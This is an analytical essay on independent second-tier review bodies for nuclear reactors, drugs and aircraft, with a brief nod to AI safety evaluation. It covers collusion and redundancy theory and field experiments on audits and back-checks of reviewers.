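# Independent Second-Tier Review Bodies for Reactors, Drugs, Aircraft and AI

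## What a second-tier review body is and how three of them work

A second-tier review body is a group of experts, separate from a regulator's project staff, who examine the staff's conclusion about a product's safety before the regulator makes its final decision. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviews the work of staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors. Panels of doctors and scientists advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve medicines. Technical Advisory Boards review aircraft projects at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). All three can only advise their agencies, which make the final decisions.

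The case for second-tier review bodies starts with how regulators' staff spend their time. Companies that want approval for a reactor, a drug or an airliner meet with agency staff over months or years, ask which tests will count, and change their plans accordingly. In aviation, according to the FAA's *Order 8100.20*, the agency and the applicant agree on a Project-Specific Certification Plan with milestones, and in the process settle broad questions such as which regulations apply. A drug company can ask the FDA for a special protocol assessment, a written agreement on a trial's design before the trial runs.

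These arrangements are sensible, because a company that learns in year six that it ran the wrong trial has wasted its own money and its patients' time. But the arrangements also leave staff judging evidence they helped to shape. An engineer who accepted a test method in year two will find it awkward to call it inadequate in year five. People who work closely with an AI developer while reviewing its safety evidence are in much the same position.

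First-tier reviewers are the staff who work directly with the company and judge its evidence first. Staff-level accommodation means that they accept weaker evidence or terms than their mandate calls for, whether from closeness to the company, fatigue, pressure or shared assumptions. Regulatory capture is a larger failure, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Accommodation can happen without regulatory capture, on a single project and among honest people. A second-tier body that reports to the agency's leaders has a fair chance of correcting accommodation, but if those leaders favor the company, it can do little except put its objections on record.

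It also matters why a reviewer accepted too little evidence. The reviewer may suspect that the evidence is thin but let it through because of friendship, a deadline or the hope of a job, or may honestly make the same mistake as the company. For example, if the manufacturer's engineers and the agency's engineers all assume that pilots will recognize a certain fault within seconds, the assumption goes untested.

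Congress addressed both favoritism and shared error in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Congressional Research Service). The act addressed favoritism by barring FAA employees from supervising the oversight of a manufacturer that had employed them within the past year, and by ending bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. It addressed shared error by requiring companies that seek amended certificates for large airplanes to support their assumptions about pilots' reaction times with test data, analysis or other technical validation. Employment rules cannot prevent shared error, because an engineer with no ties to a company may hold the same mistaken belief as its staff.

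### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The ACRS is the oldest of the three. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, formed it in 1953 by merging two earlier committees. Congress wrote it into law in 1957, after the commission issued a construction permit for the Fermi reactor in Michigan despite the committee's unpublished doubts.

The legal basis for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is two short passages of the Atomic Energy Act. Section 29 allows up to fifteen members, whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms and who choose their own chairman. Section 182b requires the committee to review every application for a construction permit or operating license for a commercial power reactor or a testing facility. The committee reviews amendments to those permits and licenses only if the Commission refers them. Its report on an application goes into the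 public record, except for any classified material.

Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt that Kairos Power is building in Tennessee, is an example of this sequence. According to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), after accepting the construction permit application, NRC staff took about fourteen months to produce an advanced draft of their safety evaluation report, which sets out their findings.

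ACRS members first studied the project in a subcommittee. The committee gives each reactor design a lead member, and its January 2026 list of assignments shows the vice chairman, Dave Petti, as the lead for Hermes (ACRS, 2026). Subcommittee meetings can begin before the staff finish their draft. The subcommittee held five meetings on Hermes, lasting about 53 hours in all.

The full committee, which meets roughly ten times a year, then took up the case. Members of the public may ask to make an oral statement at these meetings, according to the NRC's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Bowen and colleagues found that, over four recent fiscal years, about 55 percent of ACRS meetings were fully open, 38 percent had an open part followed by a closed session on companies' proprietary information, and the remaining 7 percent or so were fully closed.

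The committee reports its conclusions in a letter. A typical one, the ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), is addressed to the NRC chairman and opens by naming the meeting at which members discussed the subject with staff. The Hermes report came 3.1 months after the staff's draft. In it, the committee recommended that the NRC issue the permit, asked for no changes to the staff's findings, and pointed out novel design features that Kairos would have to address when it applied for an operating license.

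If the committee has recommended action, the staff then publish a response explaining what they will change or why they think no change is warranted. The staff had nothing to fix for Hermes, and their final report followed in less than a month. At Grand Gulf in Mississippi, a company wanted an early site permit, which approves a location before any decision to build. The ACRS told the staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi River. The staff asked the applicant for further information and analysis, and included the results in a final report that came out 3.7 months after the committee's.

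The commissioners make the final decision and resolve any remaining disagreement between the ACRS and the staff. After the staff finish the safety report and a separate environmental review, there can be up to two hearings before the Commission grants a permit or license. Hermes received its construction permit about two years after the NRC accepted the application.

*The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, calls the committee a "mandatory second regulator" that merely repeated work the staff had already finished. Bowen and colleagues, who include former NRC chair Richard Meserve, disagree. They say the staff check whether an application complies with the rules, while the committee works from the top down and concentrates on the main safety issues of the plant as a whole.

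The Hermes figures support the second description. Fifty-three hours of subcommittee meetings, even with much reading beforehand, cannot repeat fourteen months of staff review. Gayed's argument is stronger for license renewals at plants that have run safely for decades, where another reviewer has less to find. Bowen and colleagues concede that some applications, particularly for designs the NRC has already approved, may gain little from an ACRS review. When Kairos applied to build Hermes 2, with the same type of reactor, the subcommittee needed only about 19 hours, and the staff published their final report two days after the committee's.

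The NRC's own regulations, not the Atomic Energy Act, require renewals to be referred to the ACRS. This requirement is in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The Code also requires referral of design certifications, which approve a standard reactor design apart from any site, under *Referral to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*. The Commission created the design-certification requirement and can repeal it, although Bowen and colleagues call it statutory.

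The Commission is now doing that for renewals. According to Gayed, a rule it published in November 2026 would end their compulsory referral on February 1, 2027. The rule has not yet taken effect, and the agency said significant adverse comments could still stop it, in an announcement Newsroom America published as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

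The NRC describes the committee as independent of the agency's staff. It is independent of the project team, but not of the agency itself. Members are part-time, work at most 130 days a year and report directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners also appoint them, and NRC employees support their work. In fiscal 2023 the committee had twelve members and the equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff.

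### FDA advisory committees

The FDA has separate advisory committees for different fields of medicine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, based on 2024 interviews with 30 current and former members, lists medical professionals, scientists, patient advocates and industry representatives among their members. Industry representatives on the drug committees cannot vote.

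Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab went through every stage. FDA staff reviewed the application and discussed the trial data with the company at length before the agency called a committee meeting for November 2020. Before such a meeting, the company and the staff normally each write a briefing paper, which the FDA publishes so that committee members can compare two accounts of the same evidence. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen published one combined document, so members had to search it for places where the staff and the company disagreed.

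At the meeting, the company and FDA reviewers present their cases, and members question both. Patients, doctors and anyone else who has signed up can speak in an open public hearing. The committee then discusses and votes on questions that the FDA has written. This means the first tier's own agency decides what the second tier will answer, and how narrowly or generously it words the questions can matter a great deal. In this case the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat one favorable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

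The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on using that route. Committee members' votes are recommendations, and the agency's leaders may set them aside.

As FDA commissioner, Robert Califf suggested in several interviews that committees could skip the vote at some meetings. Committee members oppose this. Of the 30 whom the Federation of American Scientists interviewed, 87 percent gave voting the highest score for importance. In a separate survey of more than 400 current and former members, 95 percent wanted to keep voting for reviews of medical products' benefits and risks. Members can be expected to value their own votes, but they are right that a vote makes the record clearer. Without the count in the aducanumab case,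 an outsider would have had to infer from a day of discussion how firmly the committee objected.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets the general rules for these committees and for the ACRS. It requires agencies to seek a balanced membership, hold open meetings with limited exceptions, and keep the committees to an advisory role unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. The Act does not require the FDA to refer any particular drug to a committee. Under a separate provision of the drug law, if the FDA has never approved a drug's active ingredient, it must either refer the application to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not.

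In practice, that alternative lets the FDA decide whether to consult a committee, and the agency has used this discretion freely. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 55 percent of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6 percent in 2021. After a committee has met, the drug law requires the responsible official to consider its recommendations and document the reasons for the final decision. The law does not require the official to reply point by point, as NRC staff do to the ACRS.

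### The FAA's Technical Advisory Boards

The FAA's boards are newer, and their legal basis is complicated. In the 2020 law, Congress told the FAA to convene an "integrated project team" whenever it receives an application for a new type certificate for a transport-category airplane. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and the transport category includes most airliners. According to Elias, the team's members must work for the FAA or another federal body, such as NASA or the Air Force, and have specialized experience in engineering, systems design, human factors and pilot training.

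The FAA created Technical Advisory Boards itself. The FAA (2022) announced that it was extending them to commercial aircraft, smaller aircraft and drones, with internal and external experts as members, and presented the change as going beyond a key requirement of the 2020 law. Neither the announcement nor Elias's account equates the boards with the project teams the agency must convene, and the two have different membership rules, although the boards can naturally be read as the agency's way of meeting that duty.

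Boeing's 777X, a long-haul jet, already had a board by the time of that announcement. The FAA aims to convene a board early in certification and to match the level of review to the project's size and the risk the aircraft could pose in service. The members, who must be independent of the project, then learn about the proposed design and how the applicant plans to show that it meets the regulations. Depending on the level of review, they look for new technologies or features whose failure could be catastrophic, check whether similar systems have caused problems on other aircraft, and carry out second reviews of the design, procedures and training.

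A board may also check whether the FAA's project specialists reviewed all the major issues and whether the right FAA offices took part. These two tasks examine the FAA's staff rather than the airplane, and they are about as direct a test of first-tier reviewers as any in the three systems.

The team reports its findings to the people running the project. Where the law requires a team, the team makes written recommendations on matters such as novel features, safety assessments and requests for exemptions from the airworthiness standards. The FAA must answer each recommendation in writing and keep both in the certification project file. Congress also asked for yearly reports through fiscal 2023 on each team's members and activities, but this falls short of publishing the team's findings.

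The law requires a board only for new type certificates, but manufacturers often bring out a new model by amending an old certificate. Boeing did this with the 777X and with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes led to the law. For amended certificates, whether there is a board depends on the FAA's own policy.

### The three bodies compared

| | ACRS (NRC) | Advisory committees (FDA) | Technical Advisory Boards and project teams (FAA) |
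|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Statute, for construction permits and operating licenses; NRC regulation, for design certifications and (until the new rule takes effect) renewals; otherwise the Commission's choice | The FDA's choice, though it must give reasons if it does not refer a drug with a new active ingredient | Statute, for new type certificates for transport-category airplanes (teams); otherwise FAA policy (boards) |
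| Who appoints members | The Commission | The FDA | The FAA |
| Are members outsiders? | Yes, part-time experts from outside the NRC staff | Yes, mostly doctors and scientists from outside the agency | Boards mix FAA and outside experts; teams have federal employees only |
| What the public sees | The committee's reports and most of its meetings | Briefing papers, meetings and votes | Little; a team's recommendations stay in the project file |
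| Must the agency answer? | Sections 29 and 182b contain no such duty, but staff publish a reply to recommendations | It must document reasons for its decision, without replying to each point | Yes for teams, in writing, to each recommendation |
| Does the advice bind? | No | No | No |

The influence of non-binding advice depends on who reads it, and the ACRS and the FAA's project teams have very different readers. ACRS reports are public, so Congress, the press and the plant's neighbors can see when commissioners depart from them. An FAA project team gets a written answer to every recommendation, but few people outside the agency see the recommendations or the answers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not require the agency to open them to the public, because it exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

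The mixed membership of the aviation boards also has a benefit and a drawback. An FAA engineer from another project already knows the rules and how the agency applies them, and can probably tell quickly when a colleague has skipped a step. But that engineer trained in the same offices and is more likely than an outsider to share the project staff's assumptions. FDA panel members have the opposite problem. They bring experience from clinics and universities, but they have only a briefing paper and a day or two of meetings to find what reviewers with the full application may have missed.

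## Theory: when a second reviewer helps and when it does not

A second reviewer can improve a regulator's decisions by finding faults the staff missed. It can also make the staff more careful, because they expect someone to check their work. Economists have mostly studied how the prospect of a check changes behavior, using models in which companies bribe inspectors. Engineers and political scientists have mostly studied how often two checks fail together.

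### Models of collusion

In the standard economic model, a principal, such as an agency's leadership, wants to know something about a company that only the company knows. The principal lacks the time or skill to find out, so it hires a supervisor. In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole added the possibility that the company pays the supervisor to hide the truth, but his model had only one supervisor.

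Kofman and Lawarrée's *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996) starts with one supervisor and then adds another. In the model, a company is either efficient or inefficient, and an efficient company earns an extra profit, π, if it can pass itself off as inefficient. In safety regulation, π would be the value to the company of getting thin evidence accepted. The supervisor always discovers the truth and can prove it. It cannot invent evidence against the company, but it can file a false report with the company's help.

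The company will pay up to π for that report. To outbid it, the principal must offer the supervisor π for honesty, so the supervisor keeps everything the audit recovers. Such a bounty might suit safety regulators better than it suits a company's owners, because regulators care more about preventing accidents than about recovering profits. But no civil service will pay an engineer a bounty equal to the value of an airliner's certification.

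Adding a second supervisor makes it cheaper to keep supervisors honest. Suppose two supervisors examine the company separately and report at the same time. If their reports differ, the honest one can prove its report is true and collects a reward *R*, while the liar receives a punishment *P*. The company now has to bribe both, so it can offer each at most half of π. A supervisor who expects the other to be honest does better by telling the truth if *P* is at least as large as the bribe. A supervisor who expects the other to lie does better by telling the truth if *R* is larger than the bribe.

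For example, if π is $10 million, the company can offer each supervisor $5 million. A reward and a punishment slightly above $5 million then make honesty the better choice, whatever the other supervisor does. A lone supervisor would have needed a $10 million reward. The principal never has to pay the reward, because both supervisors tell the truth and neither catches the other lying.

This answers the question of who polices the police, since the principal needs no third supervisor to watch the other two. However, the supervisors must not communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. Regulatory reviewers do communicate, and they deal with each other repeatedly. NRC staff spend hours briefing the ACRS, and the same people meet again on the next reactor.

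Two supervisors also cost twice as much as one, so the principal may want to send the second only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarrée found that this fails if the supervisors always know who went first or if they never know. When they always know, the company has already paid the first supervisor by the time the second arrives, so it will pay up to the whole of π to keep the second quiet. The principal cannot offer a larger reward than that, so the second supervisor also takes a bribe, and the first has no reason to fear being reported. Kofman and Lawarrée propose telling the second supervisor the order only sometimes, and not telling the company when. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe will then demand more than the company finds it profitable to offer.

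In the reactor, drug and aircraft systems, everyone knows that the staff review first, so a second-tier body would add little unless it were harder for companies to win over than the staff. The same economists had assumed such a difference between reviewers in an earlier model, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993). In that model, shareholders can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may send in the external auditors at random. Kofman and Lawarrée also found that harsh penalties have a drawback, because a manager who faces a heavier punishment will offer the auditor a bigger bribe, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

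The external auditor in this model is honest by assumption. Whether real committees deserve the same trust depends on who appoints their members and where those members earn the rest of their income.

*On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) deals with a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so must reward both for refusing bribes. If most auditors are honest, the principal may do better to tolerate some collusion than to pay to prevent all of it. A regulator with mostly conscientious staff could likewise decide not to send every routine case to a committee.

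Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, proposed splitting the work between regulators instead of repeating it. A regulator who knows only part of what a company wants to hide can conceal less in return for a bribe than one who knows everything. They showed that dividing tasks among several self-interested regulators can reduce their discretion to do harm, and that competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. Their proof requires that the regulators make only "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever it has to hide. At a drug agency, one team might agree on a trial's design and another judge the results, so that nobody judges a trial they helped plan.

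These supervisors all look at the evidence before deciding whether to lie about it, but a supervisor can also agree not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, found that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Reviews of reactors and airliners are expensive, so the danger remains. A second tier also has more difficulty correcting this kind of collusion than correcting a lie. A committee that reads a staff report can notice a conclusion that the evidence does not support, but the report will contain no sign of a test that nobody requested.

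### When exposure deters accommodation

Most staff-level accommodation involves no bribe. A reviewer who accepts thin evidence may gain a met deadline, an easier month, or good relations with engineers she will see again next year. Call the value of these gains *b*. Suppose that a second-tier body exposes the accommodation with probability *q*, and that exposure costs the reviewer *L* in reputation, promotion or pride. Accommodation is then worth *b* − *qL* to her, and the second tier deters it when

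*qL* > *b*.

Suppose *b* is 10, *q* is one half and *L* is 30. The expected loss, *qL*, is 15, which is more than *b*, so the reviewer holds firm. If the second tier gives its advice in secret and only her supervisor learns of the criticism, *L* might fall to 15. The expected loss then drops to 7.5, and she gains by accommodating the company. The same happens if the advice stays public but the company wins over the second tier half the time, because *q* falls to one quarter.

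Publicity can also bring in other critics. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled a regulator who may side with the industry, and a public hearing at which advocacy groups can challenge the regulator's proposal. The value of the hearing depends partly on how well those groups act as watchdogs. Open ACRS and FDA meetings give such groups a similar opportunity. The FAA's unpublished reviews do not, so secrecy lowers *q* as well as *L*.

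A committee can expose problems only in the cases referred to it, so *q* is the chance of referral multiplied by the chance that the committee then finds the problem. If FDA committees found 70 percent of the accommodations put before them (an invented figure), the drop in referrals from 55 to 6 percent of approved drugs would have cut *q* from about 39 percent to about 4 percent. To deter a reviewer, her loss from exposure would have had to be 2.6 times her gain from accommodation before the drop, and nearly 24 times after it. Even a strict committee is therefore a weak deterrent if it rarely meets, although these figures overstate the decline if the FDA still refers the drugs on which accommodation is most likely.

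Committees can also criticize sound work. If a committee criticizes a strict reviewer with probability *f*, she compares −*fL* with *b* − *qL*, and she stays strict only if (*q* − *f*)*L* > *b*. A committee that criticizes good and bad reviews equally often does not deter lax review, however large *L* is. The bribery models leave this problem out because they assume that an honest supervisor can always prove the truth, which reviewers of a new reactor design or a disputed drug trial can seldom do.

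None of this applies to honest mistakes, which a second tier can correct only by noticing what the staff missed.

### The arithmetic of missed faults

Suppose the staff miss 20 percent of serious faults and the second tier misses 30 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, of the faults. Adding the second tier therefore cuts missed faults by 70 percent, even though it is worse than the staff at finding them.

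Errors are correlated when the faults that one reviewer misses tend to be those that the other misses too. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If the two tiers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of faults that both miss rises from 6 percent to about 15 percent. The second tier still finds 70 percent of all faults, but it catches only about a quarter of those the staff missed. At a correlation of about 0.76, the highest possible with these miss rates, it catches none of those.

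Staff may also relax because they know someone will check their work. If their miss rate doubles to 40 percent and errors remain independent, the two tiers together miss 12 percent, still less than the 20 percent that careful staff would miss alone. The second tier stops helping only if the staff's miss rate more than triples, to above 67 percent, since 0.67 × 0.3 is about 0.2.

But the margin is large only when the two tiers' errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the second tier stops helping once the staff's miss rate passes about 31 percent. If the staff relaxed and their miss rate rose to 40 percent, the regulator would be worse off than without a second tier.

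| Staff miss | Second tier misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No second tier | None | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 0 | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |
| 40% | 30% | 0 | 12% |
| 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 23% |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but independence is hard to achieve even when people try. Jack Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, summarizes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same requirements, then ran a million tests on each one. Many programs failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent errors for that problem.

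Hardware designers have made similar mistakes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines how regulators rely on duplicate systems and assume that these fail independently. One of its cases is a DC-10 airliner that lost all three hydraulic systems, which experts had judged practically impossible.

Two reviewers can fail together in two ways, and each needs a different remedy. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, separated cascading failures, in which one failure induces another, from failures with a common external cause. If a committee misses a fault because the staff's briefing left it out, the failure has cascaded, and giving the committee its own access to the company's data would help. If both groups learned the same wrong assumption about how quickly pilots react, the failure has a common cause. More data of the usual kind will not help much, and the committee needs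 members with different training or a new test.

### The dispute over redundancy

*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, is the classic defense of duplication in government. Administrators of the time saw overlap between offices as waste. Landau opened with a flight that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He argued that commercial airliners are reliable because they are highly redundant.

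Landau also drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that enough unreliable parts can make a reliable whole. In an extract reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau says it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". The political scientist Jonathan Bendor gave the example of a car whose brake circuits each fail one time in ten. If the circuits are independent, two fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

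Landau had another argument that does not depend on multiplying probabilities. In an organization with the smallest possible number of parts, "error could not be detected", according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). An agency with one reviewer has nothing to compare that reviewer's answer with. If a second reviewer disagrees, the agency knows at least one of them is wrong and can investigate.

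After September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In the best-known argument against redundancy, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Sagan gave three reasons: extra parts can cause joint failures, people shirk when they expect others to do the work, and people take greater risks when they have a backup. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes these reasons at length.

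Sagan illustrated joint failure with a hypothetical airplane in which 40 percent of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, also knock out every other engine. If each engine has a small chance *p* of failing on a flight, a single-engine airplane loses all power with probability *p*. With two engines the chance is about 0.8*p*, nearly all of it from one engine's failure knocking out the other. With three it is about 1.2*p*, worse than with one. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

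A second-tier body's mistaken endorsement could persuade doubtful staff to drop a sound objection. This is probably the closest equivalent to an engine fire that destroys an airplane, though a second-tier body is unlikely to ruin the staff's work in the same way.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is Sagan's main example of people trusting a backup too much. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, with the second as a backup for the first. The night before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, worried that cold weather would stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior Thiokol managers at first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle was destroyed.

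The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that NASA's procedures for judging acceptable risk had gradually made dangerous launches seem normal. Sagan replied that this does not explain why the engineers and managers failed to demand more time. The two explanations are compatible, and the managers' change of mind is good evidence that the backup ring mattered. The managers treated the two rings as independent, although a single cause could disable both.

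In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn challenged the size of the shirking effect. Sagan's illustration started with a guard who was 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six was useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The force then became far more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version, and although it eventually declined, it never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force's effectiveness soon approached 100 percent and stayed there. No public data showed which version was right, so Bunn proposed measuring the effect in mock attacks.

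This disagreement matters less for second-tier review, which adds one layer of checking, not five. If guards' failures are otherwise independent, a second guard raises the force's effectiveness from 75 to 84 percent even on Sagan's more pessimistic assumptions, and to 87 percent with Bunn's multiplier of 0.85. Correlated error is the more serious objection. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported only two of Sagan's three hypotheses. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* argues that blanket criticism of redundancy is misguided, because redundancy's value depends on how common joint failures are, and that effort is better spent on finding and reducing the causes of those failures.

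Reviewers have their own views about the right outcome, which affects whether adding a second one helps. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agents to assign to a task when the agents may want different policies from hers. Redundancy can help the leader when the agents' goals conflict with hers. It helps less if even one agent largely shares her goals, and several agents can then do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. It can also be unnecessary if she can take the task away from an agent. By this reasoning, a second tier is most useful where the first reviewer's staff favor the company under review and their leaders cannot easily replace them.

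### Predictions that evidence can test

Knowing that a second review is coming could deter staff from lax reviewing, so that they demand stronger evidence from the company, or it could lead them to shirk and let more through. Researchers can separate the two effects in controlled experiments by telling only some reviewers that someone will check their work.

Records of real decisions are harder to interpret. If a committee nearly always agrees with the staff, the prospect of review may have made the staff more careful, or the committee may miss the same errors they do. A better test is whether the committee had raised faults that accidents or new trials later revealed. If correlated error is the main problem, most of the faults a committee catches should be found by members whose training differs from the staff's, or through data the staff had not used.

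If advice is effective because it is public, we would expect agencies to change course more often after public criticism than after equally good confidential criticism. We would also expect companies to submit weaker evidence when they know a committee will examine it, if a second review encourages risk-taking.

The NRC may soon provide its own test, because compulsory ACRS review of license renewals is planned to end in February 2027. If it does, staff who had been relying on the committee to catch problems should become more careful with renewals, while staff who had been careful because the committee would check their work should become less careful.

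## Controlled experiments on checking the checkers

The controlled experiments come from pollution audits, village road building, hospital medicines and laboratory tasks. Nobody has randomly assigned reactor, drug or aircraft applications to a second-tier body. The existing experiments can still test whether people work more carefully when someone may check their work, or less carefully because they know someone will check it.

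### Auditors who know someone may repeat their work

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who takes readings on three visits and sends a report to the state regulator. Plants under this system paid about $480 for an audit, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

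Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for two years. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of these, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
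- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors.

The repeat visits were back-checks, which test a reviewer by redoing part of the reviewer's work. The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditor, typically about ten days later. Their colleges never audited this class of plant, so they had no business to lose by embarrassing anyone. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

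(auditor's reading − engineers' reading) ÷ standard deviation of the engineers' readings.

They averaged the water results and the air results separately, then averaged the two figures. A score of zero meant the auditor and the engineers agreed, and a negative score meant the auditor had understated pollution. Because positive and negative differences cancel out, the score mainly detects auditors who consistently skew their readings in one direction. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

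Late in the experiment, the engineers also visited plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new arrangements were about 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some false reports continued, and a suspicious number of these auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

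The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system, although capping a few extreme readings roughly halves that estimate. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

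Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much the back-checks achieved alone. It can rule out the possibility that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one. Two results hint at what the separate parts did. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, though this comparison over time was not randomized. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a surprise back-check at one of them.

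Duflo and colleagues expected back-checks alone to be weak, because an auditor who depends on plants for work still profits from a reputation for leniency. The full package raised the chance of exposure and reduced the gain from leniency. A regulator that copied only the back-checks should expect a smaller effect.

The result probably applies best to private reviewers whom companies choose and pay. A drug company cannot dismiss its FDA reviewer, so there is less of this pressure to remove. The engineers could also settle a dispute by taking a measurement, whereas an expert committee usually has to judge whether an argument is convincing. Still, parts of a safety review can be repeated in much the same way, for example by rerunning a sample of a drug reviewer's statistical analyses, a reactor engineer's calculations or an AI evaluator's tests.

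### What the threat of an audit can do

An earlier trial in Indonesia isolated the effect of expecting an audit. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money, at an average cost of about $8,900 per project. Normally a village had a 4 percent chance of a central government audit. After the money was awarded but before building began, 283 villages learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

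To estimate how much money had gone missing, engineers dug ten core samples from each road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel the road contained. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears without any theft.

Missing spending on the roads and attached works, such as culverts, was 29 percent in villages without the audit threat and 20 percent in villages with it. The difference was similar for the roads alone, but one analysis put it at only about five percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Olken estimated the overall reduction at about eight percentage points.

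The engineers took their measurements before most of the promised audits. Villages that had already been audited did no better than those still waiting, so the improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Olken found no improvement in cheap aspects of construction, such as the shape of the rocks and the grade of the road. As theory predicts, the threat apparently made officials more honest but did not make them more skilled at building.

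About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, rather than proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced reelection within two years, and Olken estimated that missing spending there fell to about 6 percent. This fits the deterrence condition well. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Regulators' staff might similarly become stricter only about what a committee usually reads.

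Olken tested public scrutiny separately. In some villages, field workers distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending barely changed on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a strong personal reason to watch, but not missing materials. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, bypassing the village government. Open meetings may therefore do little for safety unless some attendees have a reason to study the evidence and the agency does not control who can speak.

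Olken's auditors checked people who spent money, not other reviewers, so the trial is better evidence about how people respond to the threat of inspection than about whether one group of experts can correct another.

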